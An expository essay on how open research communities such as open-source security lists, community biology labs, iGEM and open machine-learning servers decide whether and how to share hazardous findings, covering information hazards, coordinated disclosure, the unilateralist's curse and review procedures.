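# How open research communities handle hazardous findings

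## Why open membership makes hazardous findings hard to handle

Open-participation research communities let anyone join, read along and contribute work without a background check or an institutional post, often under a pseudonym. They include many of the programmers who hunt for security flaws in free software, the hobbyists who run shared biology labs, and the volunteers who build and study AI models in public. Sooner or later a member comes across a hazardous finding, meaning a result whose spread could help someone cause serious harm. Universities, companies and government laboratories have routines for such results, but those routines depend on control over people, and open-participation communities have very little of it.

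Suppose a volunteer on a public chat server finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it works on several commercial models. The volunteer posts it in the main channel with some sample answers and asks whether anyone can reproduce it. Several hundred people can read the channel, and the moderators know perhaps thirty of them. Six hours later a moderator wakes up, sees the message and deletes it out of concern. By then an unknown number of strangers have copied it. The server had no rule about such posts, and its purpose is to let people share early results for others to check.

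### Terms

The message in the example is dangerous because it is true. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed about thirty types, a few of which matter a great deal for research. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in the example, the jailbreak text. An idea hazard, such as the news that several models share a weakness, needs no specifics, because a capable reader who learns that something is possible can often work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out that a piece of public knowledge is especially potent, which saves an attacker from having to search for it. Deleting the message may have made things worse. Bostrom warned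 that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the information is valuable. He did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term "dual use" in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms-control officials now mostly apply it to technology with both civilian and military uses. This section uses the term in its broadest sense, for anything that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. That includes a great deal of ordinary research, including nearly all research on how AI models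 fail.

Vetting means checking a person's identity, record or purpose before giving them access to something. In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and the public learns of it after an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has arranged such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC says the flaw is kept private at first because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until the remedy arrives. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says the centre avoids the phrase because nobody agrees on what is responsible. Software companies object to publishing before a patch exists, while finders think it irresponsible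 to take so long over the patch.

### Three communities

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and reuse. The people who look after its security include maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, staff of the distributions that package the software into operating systems, and researchers with or without an employer. Much of their discussion takes place on public mailing lists. A person joins oss-security, one of the best known, by sending an empty email and confirming the address. Non-members may post too, and anyone can read the archive. Moderators read newcomers' messages before they go out, until the person has proved responsible, but the stated purpose is to keep the discussion on topic and positive. The typical hazardous finding here is a flaw that would let an attacker take over other people's machines. It is most dangerous when it comes with a working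 exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. During the drafting of the list's charter, JB (2008) wrote that the organisers would ideally receive test cases that trigger a flaw, and did not want tools that someone could use maliciously.

Community biology takes place in shared labs outside universities and companies, most of which run on volunteers and membership. According to *About DIYbio.org*, DIYbio.org, an early hub of the movement, began one night in May 2008, when about 25 people met in the back room of a Cambridge pub. They included graduate students, software engineers, a few professors, and a teenager with his father. The field is still small. For *Short on time and big on ideas*, De Lange et al. (2022) interviewed sixteen managers and members from eleven labs, half of all the suitable labs they could identify worldwide. Randall (2026), who co-founded a lab in Durham, North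 Carolina, told the DIYbio mailing list in May that the movement had not died but "just went local"; the Durham lab has eight or nine active members. SynBioBeta reported that a Wilson Center survey of 359 DIY biologists found over 90% of them working in group spaces, so solitary work is rare.

Far more people come to biology through iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams design and build biological systems. According to iGEM, it began in 2003 as a class of 16 at MIT. More than 400 teams took part in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)*. *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row* (Imtiaz, 2026) puts the figure for November 2026 at over 430. Students join through a team, and every team needs a principal investigator who is responsible for it, so iGEM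 is less open than a mailing list. In a shared lab or a student team, a hazardous finding would be a method or a genetic sequence that could help someone make an organism more dangerous.

Open machine learning has the fewest entry requirements. EleutherAI, its best-known research group, started in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and most of its early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *EleutherAI* that the whole organisation was a server on Discord, a chat service. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Everyone on the server could read and search every conversation, except in a few channels for administration and moderation. Two other research groups, BigScience and LAION, were less open. BigScience worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace, and LAION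 did much of its early-stage research on a second, private server. People also share open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, on platforms such as Hugging Face. Hazardous findings in open machine learning include jailbreaks, capability insights (findings that would help others build more powerful AI systems) and sometimes the models themselves.

### The tools that open communities lack

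An open-participation community can ban an account, but only after the person has posted the hazardous finding. That person keeps everything they have read and can create a new account in a few minutes. By contrast, a weapons laboratory investigates its staff before granting them clearance, and a company can include a confidentiality clause in its contracts and dismiss or sue anyone who breaks it.

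A hazardous finding is harder to contain when more people know about it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues discuss the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many people can act alone, so the least cautious of them in effect decides for everybody. They have rival AI companies in mind, but the same problem arises in a chat channel. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% for a team of ten (1 − 0.99^10) and about 87% for a channel of 200 (1 − 0.99^200). Real members do not act independently, and a request from a respected moderator may sway most of them at once. But it will not sway all of them, and a group that does not choose its members cannot exclude the reckless ones.

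Hazardous findings used to be safer to share because few readers could act on a technical result. In biology, at least, that protection has weakened. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in bioscience performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when language models helped them. Some protection remains, because doing well on these tasks doesn't mean someone can do the laboratory work. The researchers classed the paper as a possible attention hazard and left out all operational detail.

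Most published advice on hazardous findings assumes that the researcher has an employer. Righetti and Boulanin list many options between full openness and full secrecy, but note that these depend on universities, institutes and companies having the culture and processes to manage risk. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards drawn from an AI company's safety and security teams. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would send every decision to withhold a result to a committee of at least three: the principal investigator, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. The volunteer in the example has no principal investigator and might not have seen a reason to ask for one. The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use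 research* (2026) that many life scientists may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential. Life scientists get more training on the subject than people who test chatbots in their spare time.

Formal publication provides some checks on hazardous findings. Many journal editors assess manuscripts for dual-use risk, though WHO notes that they do so voluntarily and inconsistently, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting at which publishers and editors were still comparing their practices. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also screen submissions, but Righetti and Boulanin found no such screening on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers usually post their papers. Chat messages go through none of these checks. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that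 EleutherAI's members thought hard before releasing a major model but could not give the same scrutiny to everything people said on the server, where they relied on community norms.

The group also had good reasons for keeping the server open. Phang and colleagues found that people working in public shared half-proved conjectures, implementation details and negative results that formal papers tend to leave out, and that ideas turned into experiments very quickly. A hazardous idea is therefore likely to appear on such a server early, before anyone has thought about its possible effects. Strangers also act on what they read there. One of the group's standing complaints was that outsiders could take ideas from the public channels and publish them without credit.

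A community can acquire some of an institution's tools by giving up some of its openness. In April 2009 iGEM excluded amateur teams, citing safety liability and the lack of any formal framework for work outside institutional labs. It later readmitted community labs on extra conditions, which iGEM (2015) justified on the ground that these labs work outside the framework of an academic institution. One condition was a legal entity that could sign contracts, which gave the organisers somebody to hold responsible. An amateur with no incorporated lab still could not enter as a community team.

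### Three questions about any finding

With so little control over people, a community has to pay more attention to the finding. Three questions do most of the sorting.

Coordinated disclosure makes sense only if researchers can report the problem to somebody able to fix it. Keeping a finding secret for a short time can do a lot of good when a fix exists, but without one there is no natural point at which to end the secrecy.

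The benefit of withholding a finding depends on how soon others will find it. If criminals will have the same result next month, withholding it delays them by only a month, and defenders spend that month uninformed. If the result would otherwise take ten years to surface, withholding it is much more useful.

Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can take information back once it is released, whereas someone who withholds it can still publish later. They think this difference should carry some weight when the consequences are very uncertain. The difference is real but easy to overstate, because attackers may harm people while the information is withheld, and publishing later does not undo that harm.

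The answers below are rough, and individual cases will differ.

| Finding | Can anyone fix it? | How soon will others find it? | Can anyone undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Yes: the maintainers write a fix and users install it | Often soon, because anyone can search the same code | No, but the information loses most of its value as users update |
| Biological method | Rarely: a vaccine or treatment may take years, if one is possible at all | Hard to say: soon for an obvious next step, much later for work that needs rare skill | No, and the method stays useful |
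| Jailbreak | In part: a company can change a model that it hosts | Probably soon, because many people are trying | No, but a company can block that particular input |
| Capability insight | No: nothing is broken | Probably soon in large AI companies, later elsewhere | No, and others build on it |

How fully a developer can fix a jailbreak depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can filter the input or retrain the model for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the jailbreak still works on the copies people have already downloaded.

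Coordinated disclosure suits capability insights least of all, because there is no flaw to report and the people best placed to use the insight are often the ones a cautious finder would least like to tell. Wasil and colleagues take their examples from companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, which chose to publish even though they had contracts, managers and lawyers. They write that the release of GPT-3 probably sped up the spread of similar models, because it brought publicity, revealed algorithmic insights and contributed to the growth of open-source tools. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build a powerful language model.

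## Deciding whether a finding is hazardous

OpenAI and DeepMind at least knew whose decision it was, but in an open channel everyone who reads a finding judges it separately. The volunteer who posted the jailbreak and the moderator who deleted it read the same message and came to opposite conclusions. Some direct evidence from biology suggests that a community can't count on settling such a dispute by asking someone who knows the field.

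### How much experienced reviewers disagree

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students to assess up to four projects each. The researchers chose these four real iGEM entries because they raised enough concern to merit a review. The projects dealt with insect vectors, non-canonical amino acids (those outside the standard set that cells use to build proteins), immune escape, and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. US policy would not have required a formal review of any of them, because none involved an agent on the official lists.

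The participants read four to eight pages about a project and then filled in a form the researchers had adapted from a 2014 US government guide. The guide covers "dual use research of concern", the official term for life-science research that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. Participants answered questions about possible harms and benefits, rated the overall risk from 1 to 5, and said which of eight strategies they would recommend. These were managing communications, improving biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse), improving biosafety (protection against accidents), studying countermeasures, more monitoring, more training, modifying the project, and stopping it.

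The experts' ratings of two projects spanned four of the five points, and the researchers found no evidence that experts agreed with each other more than students did. Experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be dual use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. On average, they rated the projects as less risky than the students did, 2.32 against 2.93. Much of that gap came from the psilocybin project, which experts rated 1.80 and students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed over whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about danger was about what "dual use" means, and one more sentence in the instructions could have removed it.

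The experts also disagreed about what to do. Two randomly chosen experts assessing the same project agreed on only about five of the eight strategies (60%). They mostly agreed about whether to modify or stop a project (81%), because few wanted to do either. On the other six strategies they agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had each tossed a coin. Students recommended more strategies per project than experts did (3.61 against 2.43), even though 29% of students and no experts thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious. One explanation the researchers offer is that experts know better how burdensome precautions are.

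Institutions usually try to deal with this by using a panel, and US policy requires at least five reviewers. But a panel of five can still miss a minority view. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts agree with them, a random panel of five has a 24% chance of including none who do (0.75^5). For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%. The panel is unlikely to raise the missing objection later, because groups that start out in agreement tend to become more certain as they talk.

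Filling in the form did not help much either. The students rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and their average rating did not change. Individual students' changes may have cancelled out, and the experts gave only one rating, so the form's effect on them is unknown. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that a checklist will alert people to a danger they have missed.

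The study was small, with 8 to 11 experts per project, and the data date from 2021, before the US government revised its policy in 2024. The experts worked alone and could not ask the project teams questions, and several complained that they lacked information. A real panel would probably disagree less. iGEM also bans the most obviously dangerous work, so the projects were borderline cases on which experts were likely to disagree. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to a university review board, but weaker reasons to ignore them in an open community, where members also judge alone, often from a single message, and where borderline findings cause most of the arguments.

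Greene and colleagues suggest several remedies. Reviewers should think in private and then each state their full view before discussion starts, so that nobody simply follows the first or most senior speaker. They should also write down what could be harmed and how, because a score alone doesn't show why reviewers disagree. Background facts would help too, such as how often similar projects succeed and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse them. Where experts already agree, a standing rule could replace the review. The researchers also want a common threshold for acceptable risk, like the one US regulators use for nuclear power, but they admit that misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident.

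Their most practical suggestion for an open community is to make precautions easy to accept. Members who cannot agree on how dangerous a jailbreak is may still agree to keep its exact text off the public channel for two days, since the delay barely inconveniences them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Unlike a panel, an open server has no step at which the group reaches a single decision, so it faces the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. This happens even though nobody in the story is malicious or selfish,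 and the group's judgement may be sound on average.

Suppose that releasing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of n members has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them gets it wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for leaks. With p = 5% and n = 20, that is 64%. With 200 members, it is practically certain. Unlike a leaker, who breaks a confidence, every member here is trying to do the right thing.

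The 5% is an illustration, and the real figure depends on how harmful the finding is. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate as the true value of releasing the finding plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person wrongly judges release to be beneficial about 16% of the time, and there is roughly an even chance that at least one person in a group of four will do so. At three standard deviations below zero, the chance is only about 3% even in a group of 20. The curse is therefore much stronger for moderately harmful findings than for those that almost anyone would recognise as terrible.

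### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One of several methods they describe is for members to pool their evidence and reasoning, but if the evidence is itself hazardous, showing it to 200 people spreads the hazard the group is trying to contain.

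Members can also discount their own judgement. Someone who thinks release is safe should consider what it would mean if nobody else agreed, because their decision makes a difference only in that case. In the paper's model, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

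More simply, members can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an existing rule or a majority vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The readers of a public server cannot be gathered in this way and often cannot even be listed, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a member imagine a vote and release the finding only if most of the people able to release it would approve.

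That method works even for someone who doesn't know who else has made the discovery. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* that even if twenty-four people have each found something and kept quiet, the twenty-fifth can still make it public permanently. They advise newcomers to check with others, ideally senior people in the field, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon.

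The 64% figure assumes independent errors, but members of a community read the same posts and admire the same people. If the 20 members were four cliques of five, and everyone in a clique thought alike, the chance of a wrongful release would fall to 19%. A vote among the 20 would also be less useful, because it would contain only four independent opinions. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which most people take their view of a topic from one guru. The guru's view then looks like the considered judgement of a majority, and anyone who thinks independently looks like a reckless unilateralist.

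*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a different objection, that the result applies only to people who act naively on their first impression. Take the essay's example of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and suppose that a paper is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. A more careful person reasons that if nobody else has published, the others must have doubts, and so holds back. But if everyone holds back, their silence is no longer evidence of doubt, and publishing looks sensible again. These considerations balance when people with a favourable impression publish only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a beneficial one stays unpublished 18% of the time. Careful reasoning therefore reduces the problem, but much less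 than a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Deference can also silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak in an imaginary vote. They reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak, but this lets a would-be leaker choose whose votes count. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that those who want to stop something should point to a specific harm.

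In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but notes that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A researcher who passes on a promising malaria drug with possible side effects does little damage, because later tests are designed to find them. In his view, the curse matters most for new technologies, areas with little regulation, and small chances of enormous harm. By this reasoning, open communities have more reason to worry than most, because a message posted on a public server goes through no later test.

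It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of letting any one person block a release, which means the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and Davis (2020) argues this further in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. Suppose a server has 20 moderators, any of whom can veto a post, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless post for a dangerous one. They will block 64% of harmless posts. If blocking a post takes three objections, the figure drops to about 8%. To get the benefits of deference, a community has to defer to the group's overall view rather than to any one worried member.

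### Questions to answer before publishing

The Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the American research institute RAND, has tried to give such judgements more structure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out 26 questions for the centre's researchers. The questions are meant to also cover work that official lists of dangerous pathogens miss, such as AI in biology.

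Researchers answer the first ten questions in under half an hour, while they are still writing the project proposal. They begin by saying whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. If not, they can skip the rest of the risk questions. Otherwise, they describe the information, the harm it could do, who could exploit it, and how severe the result might be. They then explain how they would reduce the risk and share their findings. They also list the project's benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard that would be lost if the work stopped or stayed secret.

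The researchers answer the other sixteen questions, which require more detail and take about an hour, within eight weeks of starting the project. They score the likelihood of four risks from 1 to 5 and consider whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to its source. They answer all the questions again before publication, since a project can produce hazards that nobody foresaw.

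Average scores for likelihood and consequences then place the project on a five-by-five grid, which leads to one of four recommendations:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish, but leave out hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

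Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone. Its lowest likelihood band can include both a 0.01% and a 1% chance of the same harm, a hundredfold difference in expected harm, so unlikely catastrophes should be considered separately. The centre's leaders make the final decision, and in hard cases they can convene an advisory board of inside and outside experts.

The team tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects. This reasonably tests whether people can complete the forms, but it does not show that two reviewers would give the same scores, and the iGEM results give some reason to doubt that they would. The written answers are probably more useful than the scores because they show the reasoning that Greene and colleagues want reviewers to spell out.

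An open community could not adopt the whole procedure, because it has no proposals, project midpoints or leaders with the power to stop work, but it could use the opening questions. The volunteer with the jailbreak could have written a few lines on who might misuse it, how badly, and what would be lost by waiting. That might not have changed the volunteer's mind, but the moderator could have responded to the volunteer's reasoning instead of just deleting the message.

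### The complaint about secrecy

Many discussions of biological risk rely on informal norms of caution. In guidance last updated in May 2024, Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who are fairly new to biosecurity to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm and to draw on well-known historical examples. One reason for this caution is a 1999 email in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple such weapons were to produce.

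Bakerlee and Alexanian also offer a deliberately contrived calculation. They suppose that a weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, adding about 2.5% to the total risk.

Some people in the field think this caution has gone too far. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts. One had found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem they were supposed to solve, because colleagues would not spell it out. This expert thought secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and makes outsiders doubt that the danger is real. Another said a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal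 of power. This expert had found too many mistakes in the reasoning they shared to trust them that much, and nobody could check the reasoning they kept secret.

Others wanted more restraint. One would make information public only when absolutely necessary. Another was irritated by colleagues who respond to a frightening paper by writing another that explains exactly how to misuse it, but also disliked being unable to discuss important issues. One organisation chose all eleven people, so it isn't possible to tell from their answers which view is more common.

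But the critics' complaint fits the evidence on reviewers. If experts disagree as much as they did about the iGEM projects, a newcomer who consults one senior person learns that person's threshold and can't tell whether another expert would share it. For a project that a quarter of experts would stop, asking one expert gives a 25% chance of hearing the objection, and asking three separately gives 58%. Secrecy makes these differences harder to correct, because people learn where to draw the line by discussing cases, and nobody will discuss the most instructive ones.

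Bakerlee and Alexanian partly answer this complaint with a list of topics they consider generally safe. The list includes, for example, a hypothetical respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate, as long as nobody speculates about the underlying biology. Members can dispute an entry on such a list and get it changed, which is hard to do with a general instruction to be careful. Some communities have gone further and written down their criteria. iGEM has a three-way rule for communicating risks, and the Linux kernel project has a test for what counts as a security bug.

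## Codes, expert advice and supplier checks in community biology

Community biology relies on shared principles, volunteer experts and rules about what people may do in the lab, and does not vet most of its members. Companies that sell DNA also run their own checks and can refuse an order, a power that no code of ethics provides.

### Two codes of ethics

In 2011 DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, brought the movement's organisers together twice to write a code of ethics. In May, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, members of North American groups, including Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley, met in San Francisco. Each meeting produced its own code. According to *Code of Ethics*, the DIYbio.org page that reproduces them, nobody has formally revised either one since.

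The North American code has seven one-line commitments and the European code has ten. They share five topics: open access, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North American code also includes respect for the environment and the value of tinkering. The European code also includes, among other things, modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), a duty to listen to concerns and answer them honestly, and accountability for upholding the code. Both codes word the safety commitment as "Adopt safe practices", and Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023) note in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* that it goes no further.

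Neither code makes an exception to transparency for dangerous results. The Europeans committed themselves to sharing "ideas, knowledge, data and results", and a member who discovered how to make a microbe more harmful could cite that line to justify posting the method. The commitment to peaceful purposes would not clearly forbid this, because it covers what people use biotechnology for, and someone who posts a method to warn or teach others has a peaceful purpose. The lines on modesty and listening to concerns offer the best support for holding back, since they at least suggest asking somebody first.

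It may be unfair to expect more of such short documents. Kuiken (2020), in *Biology Without Borders*, writes that the organisers never meant the codes to be static or expected every member to adopt them. He values them for strengthening a culture of responsibility, but says they cannot replace safety procedures. In 2019 the Global Community Bio Summit, an international meeting of community biologists, adopted a newer ethics document with twelve principles phrased as questions. One question, under "Transparency", is how labs can stay honest and open about their failures. Such questions may start a useful discussion, but a member with a hazardous finding still has to decide whether to post it.

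### Ask a Biosafety Expert

In January 2013 DIYbio.org also launched Ask a Biosafety Expert, a web portal where anyone could put a safety or security question to a panel of volunteers from the American Biological Safety Association. This suited an open community well because a person working alone could get a professional opinion without joining a lab, holding a professional position, or first describing the problem to a public mailing list.

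According to DIYbio.org's *Safety* page, the service ran for several years. Mehlman and colleagues report that it closed because of the cost of liability insurance, since a volunteer might be sued if someone was harmed after following the volunteer's advice. Kuiken likewise concludes from the experience that such a service needs insurance and will struggle to get it without dedicated funding. By 2023, Mehlman and colleagues could find only one place where independent experimenters could still seek advice, the Slack workspace of Just One Giant Lab, an online lab that had set up a biosafety advisory board during the COVID-19 pandemic.

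They propose a replacement, a volunteer review board to which experimenters could voluntarily submit projects. To encourage submissions, the board could arrange liability insurance for experimenters, as amateur rocketry associations do for their members. An experimenter who had followed the board's advice could also use that as a defence in court.

Mehlman and colleagues also considered a cheaper option, in which experimenters would describe their plans in a blog post and anyone in the community could comment. They worried that this would put off people who wanted privacy, and that the quality of the advice would depend on who replied. A public request for advice about a hazardous finding would also reveal the finding, whereas the proposed board would keep submissions confidential if asked.

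### Rules inside the lab

A shared lab has an advantage over a chat server because it controls the space where people work. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and their project for safety. When they lack the expertise, they consult an outside advisory board, which the lab recruited in December 2011 from universities, government and industry. According to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, the board also checks whether certain projects are suitable for the lab, ensures that members follow the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, and helps keep hazardous chemicals to a minimum.

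The community lab BioCurious requires everyone who works in its wet lab to take a safety orientation, whatever their qualifications, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. Its safety committee reviews any request to use an organism that is not on an approved list, and can approve, change or reject the experiment. Most community labs allow only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest containment level, which is for work that poses no significant risk to health or the environment. Mehlman and colleagues found at least one exception, a lab in Berkeley that permits Level 2 work, which involves moderate hazards. In 2020 a group of the movement's safety leaders published a 260-page handbook, which recommends that every lab appoint someone to screen projects, give that person a committee, and find outside experts to consult.

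Some labs also have contacts at the FBI whom organisers can call if a member's behaviour worries them. In 2004 and 2008 agents raided basement laboratories suspected of holding dangerous chemicals, but the bureau later turned to outreach, sending observers to meetings and getting to know lab organisers.

Nearly all of these rules concern materials and procedures. BioCurious's code of conduct, for instance, requires members to clear their protocols with the safety group, declare every reagent in advance and keep genetically modified material in the lab where they made it. It has no rule about what members may write down and post online. That is reasonable for preventing accidents, which were the main worry, but a member could follow every rule and still publish a hazardous finding.

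Sundaram (2021), a researcher outside the movement, argues in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much self-regulation and oversight already exist. Sundaram also challenges two assumptions behind those debates: that an unregulated lab must be unsafe, and that official oversight necessarily makes practice safer.

For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. The Canadians strongly favoured self-regulation. They said members watch over and guide one another, and that it is hard to make progress without the community's help. One thought community labs were too small for the mistakes and illegal acts that occur at universities. A few disagreed, and worried about visitors who knew little about safety.

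Eireiner also found that home laboratories are a key part of the Canadian scene, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can manage alone. Eireiner recruited people through events, community labs and referrals, and acknowledges that those who work alone at home may be underrepresented. Mutual oversight is also least likely to reach those people. The interviews are good evidence of what well-connected members believe about self-regulation, but not of how they would act if one of them found something dangerous.

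### How iGEM reviews projects

The student competition iGEM has a much more formal system. It begins with a "White List" of organisms and genetic parts that iGEM considers safe to use in a standard laboratory. Every team fills in a safety form describing its project's risks and how it will manage them. According to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021), that year's teams had to send a first version by 25 June and a final one, signed by the principal investigator, by 1 October.

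A team that wants to use anything outside the White List must also send a check-in form explaining what it wants to use, where it will get it, what it will do with it and what could go wrong. The team may begin only after iGEM's safety committee approves the request. The 2018 rules that Kuiken describes banned teams outright from using organisms from the two most dangerous risk groups, working in high-containment laboratories or releasing anything they had made.

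Two commercial partners do much of the checking. At one, certified biosafety and biosecurity professionals read the forms, while the other screens the genetic parts for possible hazards. Both pass their concerns to the committee, a group of volunteer experts from industry, universities and government, which makes the final decision. iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019) provide for immediately disqualifying a team that breaks the safety rules and referring it to a separate conduct committee. Under the 2018 rules, a disqualified team could return if it brought its project into line. iGEM also gives a special award for safety and security, and teams must show that they have considered their project's effects on society to win a silver or gold medal.

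The main elements were still in place in 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026), which has long had a seat on the committee, wrote in March that competitors must assess biosafety and biosecurity risks, including dual-use potential. Committee members spend the year before the final event preparing tools, guidance and policies.

Control lists miss some hazards, as iGEM learned in 2016 when a team tried to build a gene drive, a genetic modification designed to spread through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance allows. The team did not produce a working gene drive, and experts told reporters that the project was not dangerous. But gene drives contain no pathogens, so they were not on the usual lists, and no iGEM rule specifically covered the team's components. Within months, iGEM wrote a policy requiring special permission for any gene drive work. To get permission,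 a team must satisfy the committee that the project is safe and will stay in the lab, and must discuss its plans with international experts on a conference call. Teams have to declare gene drive work themselves, so the policy depends on their being honest and recognising what they are making.

A team from Bielefeld in Germany showed in 2018 that students can recognise an unusual hazard without a list. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article about iGEM's experience, describes how the team planned to engineer bacteria to recycle electronic waste, then realised that someone might use them to damage working devices. The danger was slight, but the team switched to a system for capturing metal from mine water. Earlier teams at the university had worked on dual use, which, according to the article, made the students more alert.

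Many other students were less prepared. The Bielefeld team surveyed iGEM participants and received 249 responses from 63 teams. Of the respondents, 61% did not know the definition of "dual use" and 60% did not know whom to contact with a concern. iGEM introduced workshops on the subject in 2021. According to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, fifteen teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects that year. Only four of them had attended workshops, one at iGEM and three at similar workshops run by local associations.

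### What iGEM teams may talk about

iGEM also has a rule for information, which community labs mostly lack. It set the rule out in 2022, in evidence to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American body that was revising its recommendations on biological weapons. According to iGEM's *Can too much knowledge be a bad thing?*, the competition encourages teams to talk freely about a risk that is already well known or that has ready countermeasures. iGEM wants other people to see teams thinking about dual use, because that makes it a normal part of the work.

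When information could help a particular group build better defences but might do harm if it spread more widely, iGEM works with the team on what to say and to whom. Occasionally a team finds a new way its work could be misused, or a weakness that nobody can readily fix. iGEM then discourages the team from discussing it and privately informs the people who need to know, so that governments can include it in their threat assessments.

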